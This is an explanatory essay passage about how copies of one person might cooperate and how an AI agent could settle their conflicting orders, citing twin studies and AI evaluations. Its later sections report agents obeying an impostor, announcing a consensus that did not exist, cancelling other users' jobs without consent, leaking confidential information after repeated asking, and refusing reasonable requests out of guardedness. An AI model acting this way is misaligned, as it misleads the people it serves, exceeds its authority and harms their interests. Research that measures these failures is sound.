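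This is a prisoner's dilemma, and two theories of rational choice lead to different choices when the players are duplicates. Under causal decision theory, a person should choose the act that would cause the best outcome. A's choice does not affect B's, and hiring a lawyer makes A $50,000 richer whatever B does, so A should hire one. B can reason the same way, and each ends up with $550,000.

Evidential decision theory judges an act by what A should expect, given that A does it. If A and B think alike, A's decision to hire a lawyer is a sign that B is hiring one too. Let *q* be the probability that B makes the same choice as A, whichever choice that is. In thousands of dollars, A's expected amounts are:

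- without a lawyer: 600*q* + 500(1 − *q*) = 500 + 100*q*
- with a lawyer: 550*q* + 650(1 − *q*) = 650 − 100*q*

The first is larger when *q* is above 0.75. For copies who woke up a minute ago in identical rooms, *q* is probably well above that. A and B disagreed about the house on their first morning, so they can't assume they will choose alike about everything. Their *q* should also fall as their lives diverge.

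Defenders of the evidential theory can point out that a pair of copies who follow it end up richer than a pair who follow the causal theory. A causal theorist can reply that A cannot choose what kind of pair to belong to, and that whatever B does, A would be $50,000 better off with a lawyer. The evidential argument also weakens if A already knows what people like A tend to choose, because A's choice then reveals less about B.

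The two theories agree about what Ada should do before the split. Suppose she signs a contract that binds both copies and imposes a $60,000 fine, paid to charity, on either one who hires a lawyer. Cheating would then leave A $10,000 worse off whether B is honest ($590,000 instead of $600,000) or cheats ($490,000 instead of $500,000). Ada's signature causes both copies to face the fine, so a causal reasoner has as much reason to sign as an evidential one. This is a strong argument for setting up the company before the scan, although the fine works only if someone can find out that a copy has hired a lawyer.

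Affection could have the same effect. Hiring a lawyer gains A $50,000 and costs B $100,000, so it is no longer worthwhile if A values a dollar for B at more than half as much as a dollar for A. This is true whether or not B hires one.

Carl Shulman describes a more drastic method for groups of emulations that he calls superorganisms. The group exhaustively tests copies of a saved mind to learn their loyalties. Members agree to be deleted after a limited time, before experience can change their values. Copies with such stable motives could cooperate even without laws to enforce their agreements. But the method depends on members still accepting deletion when the time comes, and those whose values have started to drift are the most likely to refuse.

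### Evidence from twins

Nobody can test copies, but identical twins have played the prisoner's dilemma against each other. Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, studied 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged about 11 to 83. The identical twins cooperated more often and more continuously than the fraternal twins.

Identical twins don't seem to be more cooperative in general. DiLalla (2006), in *Social Development of Twins*, describes a related experiment in which twins aged 8 to 12 played with an unfamiliar twin instead of their own, and the identical twins were no more cooperative than the fraternal ones. In DiLalla's own study, five-year-old twins of both kinds were slightly less friendly to an unfamiliar child than children without a twin. The effect was small, and parents' ratings showed no such difference at ages 10 to 15, so the finding only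 faintly supports Hanson's worry about inward-looking clans.

Identical twins are also better at making matching choices without discussion, which is what the evidential argument for cooperation requires. *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* compared 53 identical pairs, 85 fraternal pairs and 42 pairs of unrelated siblings of the same age, all between 7 and 13 years old. The children answered questions on their own and then while trying to match their partner. The identical twins agreed significantly more than either other group.

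The more alike twins are, the more they can reveal about copies. Segal (2017), in *Twins Reared Together and Apart*, reports that identical twins' scores on personality scales typically correlate at about 0.5, whether or not the twins grew up together. For IQ, the average correlation among identical twins who grew up apart is 0.73. Two new copies would have a correlation of 1 on both.

As a rough illustration, suppose that half of all people would hire the lawyer and that twins' choices had a correlation of 0.5. Twins would then choose alike 75 percent of the time, which is the break-even point in the example. New copies should agree much more often than that, at least for a while. However, a personality score is only a loose guide to a single decision.

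Segal also asked separated twins how they felt about each other after they had met. About 80 percent of the identical twins felt closer to or more familiar with their twin than they would with a best friend, compared with about 60 percent of the fraternal twins. Only 20 to 30 percent felt that way about the unrelated siblings they had grown up with. She thinks noticing how alike they are draws twins together. If so, copies should be drawn together even more strongly.

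It can fail, though, as it did with Jack and Oskar, identical twins whose parents separated when the boys were six months old. Jack grew up in Trinidad in his father's Jewish faith, and Oskar grew up as a Catholic in Nazi Germany, where he joined the Hitler Youth. They met at 20, disagreed about politics and history, and parted with no plans to meet again. They took part in the Minnesota twin study in their forties. Each realised that if they had been switched as babies, he would have held the views he now hated in his brother.

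Copies would have one advantage over Jack and Oskar, since they would start with the same opinions and decades of shared memories. But twins don't wake up remembering the same life as their own, with the same house and the same fiancé, so a study of twins playing for small stakes can't show how copies would behave.

### Control of the copying

A company or a clan is useful only if its members can own something. Caplan, who predicted that most emulations would be "effectively slaves", doubts that emulations could. He argues that most people would not see them as human, so the law would not protect them, and that whoever controlled the copying could pick docile people to copy. He thinks the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that employers don't know what each worker can do, and copying removes that uncertainty. An employer could make a few dozen copies, threaten their lives,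 see how much they achieved and demand the same from all the others.

Caplan therefore sees no reason for emulations to form clans. They would belong to their owners' teams, and humans would hold all the wealth. He doesn't regard this as a catastrophe, because he thinks emulations would not really be conscious.

Hanson answers in *The Future of Slavery* that control by pain suits only some work, such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. Complex jobs need attention and initiative, so owners have often let skilled slaves make their own decisions and keep some income. He expects most emulations to do complex jobs, for which debt would serve an employer about as well as slavery. He had written earlier, in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, that he knew of no research claiming that robot-like or tortured workers are the most productive in modern jobs. Hanson reports in *Caplan Debate Status* that Caplan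 offers the Soviet Union's nuclear scientists as a counterexample.

Hanson also points out that slaves have usually been a minority, and puts them at about 10 percent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. The economist Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objects that this review of the literature was too quick and that some of its statements are wrong. The figure for the South is far too low, since the 1860 census counted about a third of the people in the slaveholding states as slaves. The argument about complex jobs doesn't depend on that number, but the South shows that slavery can dominate a region's economy where the work suits it.

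Low wages might also make slavery unprofitable. Hanson expects competition to push wages close to the cost of running an emulation, which would leave little for an owner to take. But by "close" he means within roughly a factor of four. If hardware cost $2,000 a year and the wage was $8,000, an owner could keep up to $6,000 a year from each copy, and could own a million copies.

Peter McCluskey points out in a comment on Caplan's post that supervision would be harder than Caplan suggests. A human who checked on fast emulations once a day would leave them alone for three or four years of their own time. An owner could use other emulations as overseers, but would then have to trust the overseers.

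Hanson's other answer is that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would have to be volunteers who expected decent treatment. Otherwise the scanners would be killing them against their will. This protects the first emulation better than later ones. Ada could refuse a scan if she distrusted the laboratory, but once the file existed, anyone who held it could start a copy without asking her. Hanson concedes that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive slave could fill a sector of the economy.

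Slaves have sometimes regained their freedom by ransom, in which the owner sells control back to the slave and the slave's associates. Ransom would be less reliable for a captured copy, even with many clan members who cared about it, because an owner who kept the file could take the money, release the copy and start another. Before paying, the clan would need proof that the owner had kept no file, which is very hard to provide because files are so easy to duplicate.

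## How an AI can act on conflicting orders from copies

Ada's agent has to know which copy is speaking before it can apply any rule about whose order counts. It can't tell A from B by her passphrase or memories, because both copies have them.

### Telling the copies apart

A machine should generate new secret passwords for A and B at random, because the copies may well choose the same one if the laboratory asks them to choose as soon as they wake up. The secrets should also stay outside the copies' minds, because anyone who later copied A would copy whatever A had memorised. The laboratory could attach a chip to each copy's machine before starting it. The chip would sign messages without revealing its secret number, and the agent would accept an order as A's only if A's chip had signed it.

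The agent also needs to know that there are two people. Otherwise, contradictory orders on the same morning look like one woman changing her mind, or a thief using her account. The copying records that Hanson expects emulations to want would help too. They could list every time someone ran Ada's scan and each resulting person's key. If B later made a copy, B2, the agent would see a new entry below B's and could refuse to treat B2's orders as B's.

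B might also steal A's chip, and would know better than other thieves where A would hide it. For a large transaction, the agent could add a question about something that only A has discussed with it since the split. The agent also has to apply its checks in every channel. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent recognised an impostor in one channel by a fixed account number, but was fooled by the same trick in another and obeyed the impostor.

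A key shows who is on the register, but not who continues Ada's life. Suppose someone secretly runs the scan and the new person, C, contacts the agent. C has all of Ada's memories but no key. The agent should refuse C's orders until someone has investigated, but it would be wrong to call C a fraud.

### What the companies' rules say

AI companies publish documents that define a model's principals, the parties it should serve, by role. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models lists three kinds: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) assigns each instruction a level of authority. Root rules, which only OpenAI can write, come first, followed by system, developer and user instructions in that order, and then by guidelines that the context can override. The application labels each message with a role, and the role determines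 the level.

A and B both write as users, so neither outranks the other. Under the 2025 document, when messages at the same level conflict, the later one supersedes the earlier one. This works when one user has changed their mind, but with two users it is the same as the clock rule, which had Ada's agent reversing itself every few minutes.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version updates the chain of command and explains how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what people want. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. More attention to context would help Ada's agent interpret an unclear order. But its years of conversations with Ada are evidence about both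 A and B, so they don't show which copy it should obey.

The levels can resolve the tie. Suppose the company that runs Ada's agent writes "sell the house only if both keys have signed" into the developer's instructions. That rule outranks both copies. But if A has the login for editing those instructions, A can delete the rule, which makes A senior in practice. To prevent this, Ada would have to set up the rule before the scan and require both keys for any change to it.

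### How current models handle contradictory instructions

A written rule is useful only if the model follows it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 14 models that anyone can download. They ran most of them with step-by-step reasoning both on and off, for a total of 26 set-ups. They had Claude Opus 5 agents write 1,080 tasks with conflicting instructions, such as to capitalise the same name in different ways. They kept the wording fixed and changed only how each instruction reached the model.

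When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95 percent of the replies that followed either one, depending on the set-up. When the instructions were in separate messages, that share was only 23 to 63 percent, and the models followed the later one more often in 16 of the 26 set-ups. Fewer than 3 percent of the replies that chose a side mentioned the conflict or hedged, according to a keyword count.

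Laddha and colleagues compared instructions from different channels, such as a user's message and a saved note, not orders from two people. But their results suggest how a badly built agent might treat A and B. If it read the night's messages as a single digest, it could obey the copy whose message was at the top, and B might learn of the sale from the buyer.

The study also casts doubt on relying on the developer's instructions. When a policy placed first in the system message conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model followed the later lines most of the time. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models mostly followed the policy, when they acted at all. The study did not include the strongest commercial models, which may do better.

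*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models, including commercial ones, as assistants to several people at once. In one task, users with different levels of authority gave instructions that sometimes conflicted. For example, a chief executive might want to halt a project while an engineer wanted to continue it. The models had to decide which instructions they should follow, then carry them out. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 94.2 percent correctly when the instructions were compatible and 86.8 percent when they conflicted. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 fell less, from 94.2 to 91.2 percent.

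Every conflict in that task had a right answer, because the users had different ranks. In another task, the users counted equally, and the assistant had to find a meeting time that suited everyone it needed to include. GLM-5.3 did best, with a success rate of 80.1 percent. An older model, Llama-3-70B, sometimes announced a consensus after a participant had said the time was impossible. A similar mistake could lead an agent to tell a buyer that A and B had agreed to sell when one of them had refused.

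Neither study tests two users of equal rank who give contradictory orders. Such a test would need a different kind of score, because there is no correct answer about whom to obey. A tester could give the agent A's order to sell a house and B's order to keep it, then swap the names, then swap which order arrives first. If the agent's decision changed, it would be responding to something irrelevant. The tester could also check whether the agent told both copies about the conflict before it acted.

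Yang and colleagues recommend checking authorisation outside the model, at least where information could leak. The same precaution suits the house sale. If a separate program releases the deed only after both chips have signed, a model that misreads its instructions cannot complete the sale.

### Five rules for the house

Suppose the agent can tell A from B and reliably follows whatever rule it has. The table shows what the agent does under each of five rules when A orders it to sell and B orders it to keep, and what it does if B then goes travelling and stops answering.

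| Rule | On the first morning | If B stops answering |
|---|---|---|
| The latest order wins | On or off the market, depending on who wrote last | Sold, once A has written again |
| Either copy may stop an act, but both must agree to start one | Kept | Kept |
| Follow standing orders | Kept if Ada ordered that; otherwise no answer | The same |
| Pause irreversible acts and ask | Kept while the agent asks | Kept until a deadline, if there is one |
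| Refer the dispute to an agreed judge | Kept until the judge decides | The judge hears only A |

**The AI could obey the latest order.** A could then write a short program that sends the order to sell again every second, and B could write one that does the same with the order to keep. Making each order stand for a week would stop the programs, but A would still win by finding a buyer during one of A's weeks. The rule does little harm when the next order can easily undo the last one, as with the heating.

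If either copy can block an action but both must agree to start one, B can extort money from A even without caring about the house. If a sale would leave A $40,000 better off, B can demand $30,000 for agreeing to it, and A would still gain $10,000 by paying. One remedy is to charge B for vetoing the sale. A's half of the house is worth $300,000, which would earn $15,000 a year at 5 percent interest. If B had to pay A that amount for each year of refusal, B would have a reason to refuse only if keeping the house was worth that much to B.

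The rule also needs a careful definition of stopping. A could cancel the insurance to pressure B and describe this as merely stopping a payment. It would be safer to let either copy stop a new action but require both to agree before an existing protection is ended.

**The agent can follow standing orders that Ada gave before the scan.** Neither copy wrote these orders to beat the other, so they are a fairly neutral guide once the agent has settled what "me" means in them. But A and B both know exactly how Ada wrote, and either could convincingly forge an old order, so the agent should accept only orders that it logged before the scan.

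Someone must also be able to change the orders. If either copy can cancel them, A can cancel the one about keeping the house. If both must agree, a copy that likes an old order can preserve it after it has stopped making sense. Suppose Ada told the agent to rent the spare room only to students, and the local university then closes. If B enjoys the quiet, B could keep the room empty for years by refusing to update the order.

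**Pausing to ask** the copies what they want might end the quarrel. If A mainly wants money for a new start and B wants the house, B can buy A's half with $300,000 from B's share of the savings. An agent that only compared the two orders would miss this deal, because neither order mentions it.

Pausing can be expensive, however. If a buyer offers $650,000 for the $600,000 house and wants an answer by Friday, B can let the offer lapse by saying nothing until Saturday. By waiting for B, the agent avoids an irreversible sale but allows a loss of $50,000 that is also irreversible.

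A can exploit the rule too, by breaking the sale into steps that each look harmless. The agent gets a valuation, puts the furniture in storage and accepts an offer that the copies may cancel for a fee of $30,000. B can still refuse at the end, but refusing now costs money. The agent therefore has to consider where a series of steps is leading. In its 2025 document, OpenAI tells models to take extra care with acts that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. The example fits here because a careless email to a buyer could start a lawsuit.

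A deadline for answers would limit B's stalling, but only if some other rule takes over when the deadline passes.

The AI can refer the conflict to a judge, who can consider reasons that a simple rule ignores, such as how much each copy has spent on repairs. But the copies have to agree on a judge, and if B benefits from delay, B can reject every candidate. Ada could have prevented this before the scan by naming a judge, or by providing that each copy names one person and those two choose a third.

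A judge who tends to split the difference also gives both copies a reason to make extreme demands. Some arbitrators avoid this by choosing one side's proposal unchanged. An unreasonable proposal would probably lose, so both copies have a reason to be moderate. For example, A might propose a sale that gives B the first chance to buy, and B might propose to keep the house and pay A $280,000.

Judges cost money, so a richer copy has an advantage if it brings one dispute after another. Making the loser pay would discourage this, though it might also deter a poorer copy from bringing a good case.

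### Adding up what both copies want

The agent could also treat the orders as evidence of what A and B want, and look for the act that serves them best overall. It would score each possible act from each copy's point of view and add up the weighted scores.

Suppose A gives selling the house 10 points and keeping it 0, and B does the reverse. If each copy has a weight of one half, selling and keeping both score 5. But if each copy gives 7 points to renting the house out for a year, that option scores 7 and wins. The method can find a compromise that neither copy ordered. The five rules can do this only through discussion or a judge.

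If the agent believes whatever the copies report, though, A can claim that selling is worth 20 points, and B can reply with 30. Such exaggeration is hard to avoid because of Gibbard's theorem, a result in economics. Roughly, if a rule chooses among three or more outcomes and no single person dictates the result, someone can sometimes gain by misrepresenting what they want.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) shows how to avoid the theorem's result in a special case. In an assistance game, a machine tries to promote what a person wants while learning what that is. The paper extends this to one machine serving any number of people. In one version, the people first work for their own benefit while the machine watches, and the machine then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. To mislead it, a person has to spend effort on things they want less. With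 a suitable method for inferring preferences, the people do best by being honest, and nobody is a dictator. Ada's agent could similarly give more weight to the weekends B spent repairing the roof than to B's claim of 30 points.

### Why the weights might change

Equal weights are the obvious choice for two new copies. But Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved that if two people have different beliefs, an efficient agent will come to give more weight to the person whose beliefs better predicted what it has observed.

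A policy is efficient in this sense if no other policy would be better for both people, with each judging by their own beliefs. Let *a* and *b* be the weights of copies A and B at the start. Suppose the agent will learn whether house prices have fallen before it has to act. A thinks the probability of a fall is *p*, and B thinks it is *q*. The result follows in four steps:

1. An efficient policy maximises *a* × (what A expects to get) + *b* × (what B expects to get), for some choice of *a* and *b*. Critch's proof of this assumes that the agent can choose between policies at random.
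2. What A expects is an average over the two possibilities. The possibility of a fall counts for *p* of that average, and for *q* of B's.
3. The part of the total that concerns a fall is therefore *ap* × (A's expected benefit if prices fall) + *bq* × (B's expected benefit if prices fall).
4. The agent can plan a different act for each possibility. To make the total as large as possible, it has to maximise this part whenever prices do fall. It then acts as if the weights were *ap* and *bq*.

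Suppose A and B start with weights of 0.5 each, and A gave a 0.8 probability that prices would fall while B gave 0.2. If prices fall, multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for B. Dividing each by their total of 0.5 gives new weights of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. If prices don't fall, B's new weight is 0.8 and A's is 0.2. If, after prices fall, a second event occurs to which A had also given a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, A's weight rises to about 0.94.

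A person who forecasts well gains more influence over what the agent tries to achieve. Critch explains this as a bet that both people would want to make. In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, but a robot with fixed, equal weights would always cut the cake in half, because 20 + 20 is more than 30.

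When A and B wake up, they have no such bet to make, because they share all of Ada's beliefs and so agree on the probability of every event the agent might observe. With *p* = *q*, the new weights *ap* and *bp* are in the same proportion as *a* and *b*. The copies already want different things, but the shift depends only on their predictions, so their quarrel about the house leaves the weights at one half each.

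The copies' beliefs will differ later, but it isn't clear that the copies should start betting influence on those beliefs. Critch assumes that each person knows what the other believes and disagrees anyway. If A expects prices to fall because A has read a report that B hasn't seen, B ought to read the report. The economist Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people who start with the same beliefs, as A and B did, cannot go on disagreeing once their estimates are common knowledge between them. Real people reason imperfectly, so copies could still disagree after sharing everything they know.

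Critch points out that efficiency does not guarantee fairness, since a policy that serves A and ignores B completely is also efficient. He also notes that people may have reasons to misreport their beliefs, and his model does not protect against that.

Another problem is that the copies, A and B, may never have consented to a bet, whereas Alice and Bob would choose theirs. After two bad forecasts about house prices, B would have only 6 percent of the influence over a house that B might be living in. The agent should not impose that on B for the sake of efficiency. If the copies want to bet, they could limit the bet to a pooled investment fund, where good forecasts are relevant and they can lose only money.

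### One shared AI or one each

Critch notes that people who can't agree on how a shared machine should behave may get separate ones. At home, this could mean "domestic disputes between domestic robots". A and B could copy Ada's agent, as long as the two versions did not both get the power to sell the house.

Each agent would then have one principal and no conflict of loyalty, but it would still have to deal with the other copy, whose interests may oppose its principal's. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) presents a test of 75 conversations for agents in this position. An agent can fail by giving the other side information or concessions under pressure, or by becoming so guarded that it refuses its own principal's reasonable requests. Neither agent would need to keep Ada's old secrets from the other copy, since both copies remember them. B's agent would mainly have to protect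 what B had learned or decided since the split, such as the lowest price B would accept.

Giving each person a separate AI agent can leave everyone worse off when the agents share a resource. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one AI serving a whole group with a team of AIs that each served one person. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a queue for software changes, patients sharing a clinic's calendar, and friends sharing a food order or a booking. Each person's request was easy to meet alone, but the group's requests could not all be met in full.

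The table gives results for two of the five models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, when team members could message each other. For the budget and the queue, the figures are percentages of the best result the group could have achieved. For the clinic, they are percentages of urgent cases in which the patient got an appointment in time and the person who lost that slot got a new one.

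| Setting | Opus 5, one AI for all | Opus 5, one AI each | Sonnet 5, one AI for all | Sonnet 5, one AI each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic, with details spread over several calls | 85 | 70 | 60 | 45 |

In the fourth setting, one person made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The shared AI met it about twice as often as the teams did. In the budget setting, when team members couldn't message each other, Opus 5's score fell to 7 percent and Sonnet 5's to 2 percent.

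The teams failed in several ways. Many agents in larger teams never did anything. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted at all fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. In the budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. In the food and booking tasks, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but it had the message in view only 47 to 67 percent of the time when it placed the order.

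Most of these failures had remedies. Clearer instructions raised Opus 5's clinic teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent across all the clinic scenarios, compared with 84.3 percent for the shared AI. Paliskara and colleagues also reran food and booking cases in which teams had failed. When a check blocked an order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams met the request in 73.1 percent of the reruns, compared with 45.5 percent when nothing changed. With the same check, neither A nor B could sign a contract while a message from the other was unread.

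The case for a shared AI is weaker when A and B want opposite things. The researchers chose conflicts that allowed useful compromises, and they assigned a value to every job in the budget, so there was a best result. No such values exist for weighing B's attachment to the house against A's wish to leave. The smallest groups also had four members, and two agents may find it easier to keep track of each other. The experiments are better evidence about the copies' joint chores, such as getting the roof repaired before winter without booking two builders.

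A shared AI also hears both sides' secrets. In one test by Yang and colleagues, assistants had to withhold confidential information from people without permission to see it. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. If A told a shared agent the lowest price A would take for half the house, B might get it out of the agent by asking often enough.

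A and B could reduce both risks by keeping Ada's agent for their joint property and each getting a private adviser. The advisers would have no access to the joint accounts, so they could not undo each other's work. The shared agent would carry out only orders that met the agreed rule, and neither copy would ever need to tell it their lowest price.
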